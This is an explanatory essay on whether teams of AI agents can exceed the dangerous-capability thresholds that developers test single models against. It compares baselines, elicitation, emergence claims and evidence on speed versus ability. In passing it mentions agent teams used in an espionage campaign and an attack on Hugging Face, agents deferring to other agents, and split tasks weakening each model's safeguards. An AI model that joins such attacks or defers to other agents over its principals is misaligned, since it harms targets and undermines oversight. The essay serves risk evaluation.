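# Do teams of AI agents exceed the risk thresholds set for single models?

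## Models, agent teams and risk thresholds

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into a defended computer network. Suppose a developer tests whether a new model, working alone, can take over a test network. The model gets through the outer defences and then stalls. This is below the level the developer has defined as dangerous, so it releases the model with ordinary safeguards. Later, a customer runs a hundred copies of the model against a similar network, with a shared message board where each copy posts the passwords it has found and the routes that led nowhere. Nobody has tested whether the copies reach the dangerous level when they work together.

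A hundred copies of a model may together be able to do something that no single copy can. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that a group can have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has, and that current evaluations fail to measure them. But the hundred copies may also get no further than one copy would with a hundred tries. To tell these cases apart, we need to define terms carefully and choose even more carefully what to compare the team with.

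### From model to team

A model is the trained network by itself, which takes in text and produces text. To open a file or run a program, it must be connected to other software, called a scaffold or, by many engineers, a harness. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines this as the system that enables a model to act as an agent by processing inputs, passing the model's requests to tools and returning results. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* repeats a formula common among developers, "Agent = Model + Harness". Any test of an agent therefore measures both parts, and a capable model can perform poorly because its scaffold is badly designed.

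*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent more exactly, as a model, a set of actions it can take with tools, a memory, and a rule π that turns its history so far into a next action. At each step, the agent uses its history *h* to pick an action *a* = π(*h*), the environment returns an observation *o*, and the scaffold adds (*a*, *o*) to the history. On this definition, an agent that drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it is still one agent, because everything happens in one loop with one history.

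A team is two or more agents that exchange information while they work on one task. Describing a team also requires specifying who can send messages to whom, and how the system combines the agents' work and decides when to stop. A single agent can look back over its own history, within the limits of its context (the text the model can take in at once), but an agent in a team has access to its teammates' work only through their messages. Kim and colleagues call this loss of information, together with the effort of coordinating the agents, a coordination tax.

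### Five ways to arrange agents

Most controlled research uses some version of the five arrangements that Kim and colleagues compared. The examples in the table are all about judging whether a company merger makes sense.

| Arrangement | Who exchanges information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | One agent reads the filings, then the news, then writes the assessment. |
| Independent agents | Each agent reports only to a program that collects the results | Four agents each write a full assessment without seeing the others'. |
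| Lead with workers ("centralized") | The lead agent and each worker | A lead agent sends one worker to the filings and another to the news, then merges what they return. |
| Peers ("decentralized") | Every agent with every other | Four agents of equal standing argue over several rounds until they agree. |
| Hybrid | The lead agent and each worker, plus some workers with each other | The worker on the filings asks the worker on the news to confirm a date, while the lead agent runs the whole job. |

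Independent agents are not a team in the sense used here, because they exchange nothing while they work. They are useful in research as a control, since they show what running many agents at once achieves without cooperation. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, the collecting program joined the agents' outputs together without comparing them or choosing among them. Best-of-N sampling, in which a scorer rates N independent attempts and keeps the best, is a much stronger baseline, so a team that beats the joined outputs may still do worse than best-of-N sampling.

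The way peer agents interact also varies between studies. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used flat teams, whose members have no roles and no manager. Each agent works in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and can read or post to a shared forum at any time. The agents never have to agree, unlike peers who must debate to reach a joint answer.

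The best arrangement depends heavily on the task. On a benchmark of financial analysis, Kim and colleagues found that a lead agent with workers scored 80.8% higher, in relative terms, than a single agent, because several agents could follow separate lines of evidence in parallel. On a planning benchmark set in the game Minecraft, every multi-agent arrangement scored between 39% and 70% lower than a single agent. In one task, crafting a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall in three turns. The lead agent split the same task among three workers, one to research the recipe, one to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and one to do the crafting, which was the only subtask worth assigning.

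### What a threshold sets off

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on current practice by an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some developers' frameworks list the safeguards or security measures that a model at that level requires. Others require a further assessment of the risk that remains with safeguards in place before the developer decides whether to deploy the model. In both cases the test result determines what the developer does next, so a model with an ability that the test missed may be released without the safeguards meant for it.

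The thresholds concern harm in the world, so a high evaluation score does not automatically mean that one has been crossed. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls a skill a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. The constraint depends on who is acting. For example, good laboratory advice may help someone who already has a laboratory far more than someone who doesn't.

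Testers cannot observe most of these harms directly, so they use proxies. The Frontier Model Forum describes comparisons with older models that developers have already judged safe, tests of particular skills that experts regard as bottlenecks, and simulations of long stretches of an attack. A model that fails such a test may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. To rule out the second explanation, testers use elicitation. They try better prompts, tools and scaffolds, let the model use more computation on each answer, and often test a version with reduced safety training so that they do not mistake a refusal for an inability. The Forum says that how far they should go depends on what a realistic adversary would achieve with its resources.

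On this view, running a model as a team is one more elicitation technique, since the links between agents are part of the scaffold. Testers can use it, so the open questions are whether they do and, if not, whether other precautions compensate.

The main such precaution is the safety margin. Elicitation is never complete, and people outside the company keep finding better techniques after release, so the Forum lists "buffer room for technique improvement" among good practices. In a hypothetical example, a model becomes dangerous at 60 points on a test, the developer sounds the alarm at 45, and the new model scores 40 after the testers' best efforts. If a team adds 10 points, the system reaches 50, which is above the alarm level but still below the danger level, so the margin is large enough. If a team adds 25 points, the system reaches 65 and the developer has had no warning. The margin also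 has to cover any other improvements made after the test. If better prompts and tools add 12 points on their own, the team's 10 would bring the system to 62, provided the gains add up.

### Three baselines

Capability uplift is an improvement over a baseline, and reports on agent teams use at least three kinds of baseline. A single-run baseline is one agent making one attempt. In a matched-budget baseline, the same model works without teammates but has the same budget the team used, measured in tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), money or agent-hours. It can spend that budget on many independent attempts or one long one. The best-member baseline applies to teams that mix different models and is the score of the team's strongest model working alone.

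The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion about whether teamwork helps. Suppose one agent breaks into a locked server in 10% of its attempts, while a team of ten agents that share notes succeeds in 60%. The team's success rate is six times that of a single run. But if the ten agents worked alone and their chances were independent, all ten would fail about 35% of the time (0.9^10), so at least one would get in about 65% of the time. In this example, sharing notes didn't help and may have slightly lowered the success rate, perhaps by drawing all ten agents towards the same bad idea.

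The 65% figure assumes that the ten attempts fail independently, which is generous because copies of one model tend to fail in the same places. If the agent's 10% success rate arose because it always opens one kind of server in ten and never the others, ten separate attempts would still succeed only 10% of the time, and the team's 60% would be a real product of cooperation. Experimenters therefore have to run the matched-budget baseline instead of calculating it from the single-run figure. The comparison also assumes that someone can recognise a success. Software can confirm that a server has opened, but nobody can tell which of ten competing designs for a laboratory procedure works until someone tries them.

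Measured results often fall between the two extremes. On a machine-learning task scored from 0 to 100, Wang and colleagues found that one agent averaged 52.1, the best of ten independent agents 69.1, and a flat team of ten with a shared forum 79.0. Of the team's lead of nearly 27 points over a single agent, 17 came from running ten agents and keeping the best result, and the remaining 10 or so came from the forum. Reporting only the single-agent and team scores would make the gain from teamwork look more than twice as large as it was.

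A fair comparison between a team and independent agents requires the same task as well as the same budget. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents running the model Claude Mythos Preview shared a forum and looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents running the same model found 21 using 6.5 million. The team found about three times as many flaws per token, but Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only each project's core directories, and roughly half of the flaws the team found were elsewhere. Within the core directories, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token.

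In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) apply a distinction from organisational psychology to mixed teams. A team shows weak synergy if it beats the average of its members and strong synergy if it at least matches the best of them. If three models solve 30, 50 and 70 problems out of 100 alone and 62 together, the team beats the average of 50 but solves eight fewer than the strongest model. Pappu and colleagues express this shortfall as a share of the best member's score, here 8/70, or about 11%. In their experiments, groups of four models discussed each problem and then voted, and on standard AI benchmarks they fell short by between 6.3% and 41.1%. Those benchmark results were compared with whichever model did best on each question, which is a hard standard to meet, so the figures do not by themselves mean that a team did worse than its best model overall.

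Each baseline suits a different purpose. Someone who wants to know whether teamwork itself helps needs the matched-budget comparison. A developer who has tested a model with one run per task, and wants to know what that test missed, needs the single-run comparison. It hardly matters then whether the extra ability came from cooperation or repetition, because an attacker can use either. The best-member comparison matters when the strongest model in the team has already passed its tests but weaker models might make up for what it lacks. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that bottleneck tests typically evaluate models in isolation and could miss a pairing in which one model is good at ideas and the other at carrying them out.

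### Four things a team may change

"More capable" can mean that a system finishes harder tasks, succeeds more often, works faster or costs less. Using a team of agents instead of a single model may change any one of these without changing the others.

The hardest task a system can finish is closest to what people usually mean by a capability. A team raises this limit when it completes work that none of its members would complete alone in any realistic number of attempts. A result from Wang and colleagues suggests that this can happen, on a task that involved putting mathematics into a form a computer can check. The best of 100 independent agents scored 19.0 out of 100, while the best of ten teams of ten scored 54.8 with the same number of agent-hours. A team can also raise the success rate, by doing more reliably what one agent already does occasionally. Short tests make the two gains easy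 to confuse. An agent that succeeds once in 500 attempts will almost certainly fail all 20 attempts in a short test, so a team that then succeeds may seem to have a new ability when it only succeeds more often.

Speed can change even when neither of these does. A hundred agents searching separate parts of a large program could find the same flaws in an hour that one agent would find in about four days. This speedup requires work that can be divided. When each step needs the result of the one before, extra agents have to wait. A speedup can still matter for safety because, as Anderson notes, an attacker working in parallel takes more actions before the defenders respond.

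A team usually costs more than a single agent because every member and every message between them adds to the cost. But a team of cheap agents can cost less than the expensive agent it replaces. Wang and colleagues estimated that ten agents running a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, cost about as much as one or two running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. At equal cost, the best of several such teams beat the best of five GPT-5.6-sol agents on four of the eight tasks they could compare. Cost matters for risk thresholds because it affects how many people could afford to produce a dangerous result. CSIS treats an increase in the number of capable actors as a concern in its own right, alongside gains in speed, scale, reliability and concealment.

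## The case that single-model thresholds understate the risk

The view that single-model tests understate the risk starts from the idea of emergent capabilities. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call a behaviour emergent when a group of interacting parts exhibits it and no part does so alone. For example, a termite colony can build a mound even though a single termite may be unable to. Ten agents that each find one flaw in a program have not shown an emergent ability to find ten, because that is only the sum of their individual results. Hammond and colleagues conclude that developers, who test models for dangerous capabilities in isolation, must start taking other agents into account. Anderson made the case again in August 2026, after several incidents in which agents acted together, including an attack by OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face.

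### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, with what would refute each premise, the argument runs as follows.

1. A team can do things that none of its members can do alone. Experiments would refute this if, on hard tasks, even well-designed teams did no better than the same number of agents working separately.
2. People will run models in teams. This is a forecast, and it would fail if cost or poor results kept nearly everyone, attackers included, to single agents.
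3. Developers test models alone, or in weaker teams than people will later run. Test reports would refute this if they showed developers trying teams as strong as any that a determined attacker could build.
4. Therefore a model that passes its tests may still reach a dangerous level as part of a team.

The three premises are empirical, and the conclusion follows from them. But the gain from using a team could still be small enough to fall within the safety margin. To show that thresholds fail in practice, proponents need evidence that the gains are large compared with the margin or can't be predicted from tests of one agent.

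Emergence matters because it limits what testers can predict from a single agent. They can measure the effect of repetition by running one agent many times, but solo runs cannot reveal an ability that appears only when agents exchange information. Anderson grants that testers might in theory draw the same worrying behaviour out of a single agent, but argues that such tests cannot show what capabilities a larger group would have.

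Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* for the companies and governments that set risk thresholds. They warn that evaluating models individually may underestimate the risk those models pose. Their only evidence for this is a study by Mangal and colleagues (2024), in which a coalition of open-source models outperformed single models that had received extra training for the task. This is weak support for a claim about dangerous capabilities. Raman and colleagues also direct their recommendations mainly at models rather than the systems built from them, because one large model typically plays the central role in such a system. To the extent that this is true, testing that model will capture most of the system's risk.

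### Proofs that safety does not add up

Two papers from 2026 try to prove the first premise. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes an AI system as a set of capabilities with rules for combining them. The closure of a set *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything the system can eventually obtain by applying the rules to *A*. Suppose the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f, which is forbidden. An agent with only u₁ can never reach f, because cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, and the same is true of an agent with only u₂. But cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, so the two agents can reach f together.

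Spera, who works at Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the method, concedes that the example is deliberately minimal and that researchers in logic and computer security have long known about the phenomenon. Spera also offers some evidence that such rules are common: 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from public benchmarks of tool use included a step that needed several capabilities at once.

Spera's theorem supports the worry about teams whose members have different capabilities, but it cannot settle whether a hundred identical copies of a model are more dangerous than one. Spera counts software services, tools and even human help as capabilities, so u₁ might be access to a database rather than a skill. If ten copies of one model have the same tools, each has the same capability set *A*. Pooling these sets gives *A* again, so the closure does not change and, in the framework, the team gains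 nothing. The framework treats an agent as either having a capability or lacking it, so it cannot represent an agent that succeeds once in 500 attempts or runs out of context halfway through. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives another formal argument that the safety of a system cannot follow from the safety of its individual agents.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report for organisations that use AI agents, states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Most of the failures it describes are failures of competence: one agent's errors spread to the others, messages lose information, copies of one model fail on the same inputs, and agents endorse one another's mistakes. These faults make a team unsafe to rely on, but they would probably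 also make it worse at a difficult attack. Only the claim that teams are *more* capable than single models bears on capability thresholds. That claim appears in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which lists among its concerns groups that acquire "collective capabilities that no individual agent possesses".

### Evidence that teams can do more

In 2025 the first premise had little direct support. Hammond and colleagues called discussion of emergence among advanced agents necessarily "quite speculative". They had no case study because they knew of no example of collective agency among agents built on large language models, or of any example that posed an obvious risk. Their closest example was a swarm of simple, termite-inspired robots that built large structures without central control.

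Experiments have since filled part of this gap. Wang and colleagues found that the best of ten flat teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and the lead was largest where single agents rarely succeeded. Only the teams had a shared forum, so these gains came from exchanging information.

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) gives the premise weaker support. Teams again beat solo agents, at a substantially higher cost, but their advantage was greater on easy tasks than on hard ones. A threshold marks something that a model cannot yet do, so if teams help mainly with tasks that a model can nearly manage alone, they will seldom take it past a threshold. However, the two studies did not use a common scale of difficulty, so a task that Wang and colleagues' small model rarely solved might have counted as easy in the coding study.

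According to the newsletter Understanding AI, researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley found in September 2026 that teams of agents outscored single agents on some benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team finished. That result supports the first premise, but it is a single task, and Understanding AI says it is unclear whether the finding extends beyond a few examples.

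Anderson suggests how exchanging information could give a team a new ability instead of just more attempts. Current language models rarely connect findings from different fields, even when they have the relevant knowledge and can work out the connection once asked. In a team, one agent can ask another to look for a particular kind of problem, and the second agent may then see how its own findings fit. This explanation is plausible, but a scaffold that put the same questions to a single agent might get the same answers. To show that the team is necessary, an experiment would have to include a single agent prompted this way.

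### The chemistry example

In their main example of a dangerous emergent capability, Hammond and colleagues imagine three narrow AI systems for chemistry. One plans research, one predicts the properties of molecules and one synthesises new chemicals. None of them can design a dangerous compound alone, but they might do so if joined in an automated cycle of testing and revision. Hammond and colleagues compare this to the actor-critic method in machine learning, which combines an actor that chooses actions without looking ahead and a critic that judges without acting. Together, the two can plan for the long term.

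Both examples show how a whole can exceed its parts, but neither shows what a team of agents adds. A program that only predicts the properties of molecules is a tool, because it does not choose its own next step. A single agent with all three programs could run the same cycle of planning an experiment, calling the predictor, sending instructions for synthesis, reading the result and planning again. If it did as well as three agents passing messages, the danger would come from the tools and the connections between them. Teamwork would add to the danger only if the three agents did better. Hammond and colleagues do not report this comparison.

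Teamwork might still matter, because a long project might not fit in one agent's context, or a second agent might notice an error the first missed. To find out, researchers would need to keep the tools fixed and change only the links between agents, as Wang and colleagues did on other tasks.

The right test depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from the tools, testing one well-equipped agent can reveal it, and this is already recommended practice. Raman and colleagues want red teams, the testers who play the part of attackers, to be able to add plug-in tools and any other enhancement that outsiders could foreseeably make. A developer may lack the specialised equipment of a well-funded laboratory, in which case its test will understate the danger, but that problem is unrelated to the number of agents. If the danger comes from teamwork, the developer has to test a team, because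 giving one agent better tools will not expose it.

Hammond and colleagues also warn that splitting work among several models can weaken each model's own safeguards, even when the models gain no new ability.

### How people run models and how developers test them

The second premise, that people will run models in teams, was largely a forecast in 2025. Epoch AI, in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), expected teams to become nearly universal because they save time, make results more reliable and let a system use more tokens than fit in a single context. On an internal Anthropic test of research ability, a lead agent with workers scored 90.2% higher than a single agent, while using 3.75 times as many tokens. Epoch AI saw that extra cost as the main obstacle. It also expected large gains only on tasks that divide into parts with little shared context. It believed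 that most economically relevant tasks do, but called the true proportion an open problem.

Ordinary customers matter less for risk thresholds than the few users who could do serious harm and the developers, who may use their models for AI research. Both groups have already run teams of agents. Anderson describes a hacking group that used several Claude agents in an espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, and Understanding AI reports that OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on one mathematics problem. The second premise is now the least doubtful of the three, and a safety case cannot assume that either group will use one agent at a time.

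On the third premise, Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, developers applied security tests only to individual systems, and Anderson found few exceptions in 2026. One reason developers rarely test systems together is that running many copies of a model is expensive. Another is that a realistic test environment is hard to build. Companies would also have to coordinate to test how their models interact, and worries about commercially sensitive information could prevent this.

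Testing a team of agents refutes the premise only if the team is a good one. If a developer assigns fixed roles by hand, and outsiders later find that agents with a shared forum and no roles do much better, the developer tested a weak team. A poorly arranged team can even score below a single agent, as Kim and colleagues found in Minecraft, and a developer who tested only that arrangement could wrongly conclude that teams add nothing.

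### Models trained to work together

Holders of this view also point to how agent teams may change. Many teams built up to 2025 relied on prompts for coordination. Epoch AI gives the example of Anthropic's research system, whose prompts specified roles, such as searching and checking citations, and how many agents to start. Epoch AI expected such instructions to disappear, much as the prompt "let's think step by step" became unnecessary once developers had trained models to reason. Developers would instead train copies of a model to interact, so that the agents could decide how many helpers to start, how to divide the work and what to do when two agents got in each other's way.

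OpenAI has begun training models to work together. In 2026 interviews described by Understanding AI, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company sometimes trains models in environments with other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to achieve objectives together. He called this "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to work through problems alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

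If training improves teamwork, experiments on prompted teams may understate what later teams can do. Some of the failures in those experiments look correctable. In Kim and colleagues' study, a lead agent needlessly divided the crafting of a single wall among three workers. Epoch AI expected training to remove this tendency to start many agents on simple tasks. The groups that Pappu and colleagues studied might also learn to give more weight to their strongest member. Some coordination overhead will remain, however.

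Teams may also improve sooner in some areas than in others. Reid and colleagues noted in a 2026 report that software engineering suits the training of agents because a program can check the results and errors surface quickly. If the same is true of training for teamwork, teams should improve faster at programming and computer security than at laboratory science, where results may take weeks. The older studies would then be a worse guide to cyber thresholds than to biological ones.

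All of this is so far an inference from how OpenAI trains its models. A direct test would take versions of a model with and without the training for teamwork, and measure how far a team of each outscores the same number of separate agents. If the training didn't increase that difference, this part of the argument would fail. Brown's account contains no such comparison. OpenAI's observations concern the agents' readiness to cooperate more than their skill at it. According to Anderson, the company believes that training agents to work under a lead agent is an important reason they defer to other agents.

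### Whether better models need teams less

The obvious reply is that developers who train models for teamwork are also making each model more capable, and a more capable model may need a team less. Brown himself partly supports this. When OpenAI announced that its 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, he said he would attribute less than 10% of the credit to the use of many agents and most of it to the underlying model. Brown has been the public face of OpenAI's work on teams, so he has little obvious reason to play them down. But his figure is only an impression, because OpenAI had not run the experiment with 1,000 agents to see whether they would have done nearly as well.

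Some of Epoch AI's reasons for using teams could also weaken over time. If teams help because one agent cannot make good use of a very long context, models that handle long contexts better will reduce the teams' advantage. Epoch AI allows that future models might do parallel work internally, without separate agents.

Wang and colleagues tested the reply on a small scale by repeating their comparison on eight tasks with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On tasks this model found easy, the best of a few separate agents soon reached the top score, so teams could add little. On tasks it still found hard, teams clearly beat separate agents, as they had with the smaller model. The stronger model therefore needed teams less, but only on the tasks it found easy.

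That distinction favours the view that thresholds understate the risk. Once a model can do something dangerous by itself, it has crossed the threshold, and it no longer matters whether a team could do it. Until then, the tasks that matter are those that are still hard for the model. If the DeepSeek result is typical, team tests will still be needed as models improve, though the thresholds in doubt will change. But teams in the coding study gained less on the harder tasks, which is a reason to doubt that the DeepSeek result is typical.

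## The case that teams mainly buy speed

Some writers accept that people will run agents in teams but doubt that a team can solve much harder problems than a single agent can. They think adding agents gets the same result sooner, at a higher total cost. If a software flaw is too subtle for one agent to find, a hundred agents would probably miss it too.

Developers often present teams as a way to save time. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it described "ultra", a setting that coordinates several agents, as a way to finish complex tasks faster, though it also called ultra its highest-capability setting. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng argues in his letter *Agents running in parallel get there faster* that reasoning models get better results by working for longer, which keeps the user waiting, and that parallel agents can improve results without the longer wait. If teams only save time,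 one agent could achieve the same improvement by working for longer.

If teams mainly add speed, risk thresholds would be easier to set. A developer could learn what a large team can do by running a single agent for long enough, and the time limit of its tests would matter more than the number of agents in them.

### Naam's ladder of returns

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that more agents bring real gains in speed but much smaller gains in intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. He thinks gains in intelligence shrink very quickly as a team grows and may stop altogether. To make "very quickly" precise, he ranks the possible returns on a ladder.

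| Type of return | How output grows | Input needed to double output |
|---|---|---|
| Super-linear | Faster than input | Less than 2 times as much |
| Linear | In proportion to input | 2 times |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | As the square root of input | 4 times |
| Power law, exponent 0.2 | As the fifth root of input | 32 times |
| Power law, exponent 0.1 | As the tenth root of input | 1,024 times |
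| Logarithmic | By the same amount for each tenfold increase | More each time |
| Sub-logarithmic | By less for each tenfold increase | More still, or impossible if output reaches a ceiling |

In a power law where output equals input raised to the power *a*, doubling the output requires multiplying the input by 2^(1/*a*). That is 2², or 4, when *a* = 0.5, and 2¹⁰, or 1,024, when *a* = 0.1.

Logarithmic returns diminish faster in the long run. Suppose every tenfold increase in agents adds 5 points to a score. Ten agents then score 5 points more than one agent, 100 agents score 10 points more, and a gain of 20 points takes 10,000 agents. Doubling the gain requires squaring the number of agents. With sub-logarithmic returns, the second tenfold increase might add only 2.5 points and the third 1.25. If the increments kept halving, the total gain would never reach 10 points, however many agents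 were added.

How much a team gains from adding agents depends on what one measures. A thousand agents translating separate documents will finish about a thousand times as many per hour as one agent, which is a linear return, but they may be no better than one agent at translating a very difficult passage. Naam concludes that the clearest evidence on larger teams points to logarithmic or sub-logarithmic returns on harder problems.

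He also cites OpenAI's own research as a case where more activity produced little extra work. For each researcher, token use grew 124-fold while the number of experiments grew only 1.6-fold, an exponent of about 0.1. This is weak evidence about teams. The extra tokens could have gone to longer reasoning or writing code as well as to more agents, and a chip shortage could have limited the number of experiments however well the agents cooperated.

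Naam says that he has less experimental data than he would like and that the returns may change. His extrapolations need even more caution. One of his charts compares measured gains with theorists' assumptions at 100 agents, and another extends the curves to a billion, where curves that look alike at 100 can be far apart. For example, a power law with exponent 0.1 multiplies one agent's output by 1.58 at 100 agents, while a logarithmic curve with the same gain from the first doubling multiplies it by 1.48. A noisy experiment could easily miss that difference, but at a billion agents the multiples are 7.9 and 3.1. His argument is therefore much stronger for teams of the sizes tested so far than for the millions of agents in his title.

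### Stepping on toes

More people can finish some jobs sooner, but usually with more hours of labour in total. Economists have long studied this trade-off and measure it with λ (lambda), the "stepping on toes" parameter. Understanding AI reports that Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, has applied it to AI agents.

Suppose one agent needs *T* hours for a task and *N* agents work *N*^λ times as fast. The team finishes in *T*/*N*^λ hours. Since all *N* agents work for that long, the total is *N* × *T*/*N*^λ = *T* × *N*^(1−λ) agent-hours. If λ is 1, the work divides perfectly and the total stays at *T*. If λ is 0, the extra agents save no time and the total is *N* times as high. For a task that takes one agent 1,000 hours, two values in between give these results:

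| Agents | Time with λ = 0.5 | Agent-hours with λ = 0.5 | Time with λ = 0.7 | Agent-hours with λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 hours | 1,000 |
| 10 | 320 hours | 3,200 | 200 hours | 2,000 |
| 100 | 100 hours | 10,000 | 40 hours | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 hours | 100,000 | 1.6 hours | 16,000 |

A team of 100 therefore works 10 times as fast using 10 times the agent-hours if λ is 0.5, and about 25 times as fast using 4 times the agent-hours if λ is 0.7. Ord estimates that λ lies between these two values for teams running GPT-5.6 Sol, and says this is in line with economists' estimates for human teams. Understanding AI quotes the range without the measurements behind it, so it is hard to know how widely it applies. λ must vary a great deal between tasks, from close to 1 for independent jobs to close to 0 when each step needs the result of the one before.

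λ stays below 1 because agents duplicate one another's work, use tokens to read messages and, in AI research, compete for chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is generally optimistic about how far AI could speed up its own development, but it names the limit that fixed computing power puts on parallel experiments as a major obstacle.

Any part of a task that agents cannot divide also limits the speedup. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, 100 agents can work at most about 9 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can work more than 10 times as fast. A power law with a fixed λ has no such limit, so an estimate from teams of 100 may be too high for teams of 10,000.

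A value of λ below 1 shows that speed rises less than proportionally with the number of agents, but it cannot show that speed is all a team provides. The formula divides *T*, the time one agent needs, so it applies only to tasks that one agent would eventually finish. It leaves out tasks that a single agent would never finish, which are the most interesting cases for a risk threshold.

λ also doesn't isolate the effect of teamwork, because agents that never communicate can still reach λ = 1. If ten agents search separately for a flaw, and each has the same small, independent chance of finding it every hour, they will on average find it ten times as soon as one agent would.

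### When speed looks like ability

Most tests have a time limit, so it is easy to mistake speed for ability. Suppose an agent's score rises by 5 points whenever it has ten times as long to work. A team of 100 with λ = 0.5 does ten hours of one agent's work in an hour, so it scores 5 points higher than a single agent on a one-hour test. With λ = 0.7, it does 25 hours of work and scores 7 points higher. A single agent could reach the same scores given 10 or 25 hours, but the one-hour test would make the team look more capable.

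If one agent's score after *T* hours is *a* + *b* log *T*, a team of *N* agents that works *N*^λ times as fast scores *a* + *b* log *T* + λ*b* log *N*. The speedup grows as a power of the number of agents, but the score grows only with the logarithm of that number. Ord's fairly optimistic estimate for speed and Naam's pessimistic one for harder problems could therefore both be right about the same team.

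An experimenter can test whether a larger team is only faster by giving a smaller team more time. If speed is the only difference, the smaller team will catch up. If the larger team can do something the smaller one can't, a gap will remain however long the test runs.

Anthropic compared teams of different sizes using Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026. According to Understanding AI, the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests) showed that 100 agents did far better than teams of 10 and 30 when all had two hours to work. With more time, the smaller teams caught up. Going from one agent to ten improved results much more than adding agents beyond ten.

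If Ord's range applied to this task, ten agents would have needed between 6 and 10 hours to match what 100 agents did in two. They would have used between 63 and 100 agent-hours, at most half of the 200 that the larger team used.

These results are good evidence that large teams mainly save time compared with small ones, but much weaker evidence that small teams mainly save time compared with one agent. The teams that Understanding AI describes as catching up had 10 or 30 members, and it does not report whether a single agent ever caught up. Ten agents may simply have worked faster than one. But exchanging findings may also have given them an advantage that one agent lacked, and ten members may have been enough to get nearly all of it. By the same arithmetic as before, a single agent would need 6 to 10 hours to match ten agents working for two hours, so a single-agent run of several days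 should be more than enough to decide between these explanations.

If a task has a maximum score and every team gets close to it, their scores will be similar even if the larger team could have done more on a harder task. Understanding AI's account does not identify the task or give the scores, so this possibility can't be ruled out.

The strongest evidence for teams so far is that Wang and colleagues' ten teams of ten did better than 100 separate agents. A defender of the speed view could object that 100 short attempts are a poor substitute for one long one. Each team concentrates ten agents' work on a single solution, so a fair comparison would be with one agent given several times as long to build on its own progress. If that agent caught up, the forum would have saved time without adding ability.

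This objection is weaker against the Microsoft and Berkeley experiments, where single agents had plenty of time. If their result holds up on more tasks, it contradicts the view that teams mainly add speed.

### Teams that get worse as they grow

Some teams get worse as they add agents. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* ("Can there be too many AI agents?"), an article from the Croatian technology press, describes a study by researchers linked to NTT Research and Harvard University in which performance peaked at 16 agents and then fell. The agents played a game in which each saw only part of a national flag and had to guess the country. They exchanged guesses directly or through a manager until at least 85% of them had agreed for three rounds in a row or they ran out of steps. Groups of fewer than 16 agents could not gather enough evidence. Larger groups split into opposing camps whose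 members kept confirming one another's answer.

The number 16 probably has little meaning outside this game, because most of the trouble in large groups came from the rule that the agents must agree. An attacker looking for a way into a network needs only one agent to find it, and that agent doesn't have to convince the others. The study is a better guide to teams that must settle on one answer, such as a group judging which of several laboratory plans is most likely to work.

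### What forecasters assume about adding researchers

Naam mainly argues against the prediction that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace. Many such forecasts rely on running a very large number of AI researchers at once, so they depend on an assumption about how much each additional researcher contributes.

In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, as Naam describes it, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is more optimistic still. It assumes that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, with the current level of the software held fixed. That is a power law with an exponent of about 1.4, on the super-linear rung of the ladder. Extending each assumption to 100 times as many researchers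 shows how far apart they are:

| Assumption or estimate | Effect of twice as many researchers | Effect of 100 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, λ = 0.5 | 1.4 times as fast | 10 times |
| Ord, λ = 0.7 | 1.6 times | 25 times |
| Eth and Davidson | 2 times | 100 times |
| Chan and colleagues | 2.6 times | About 570 times |

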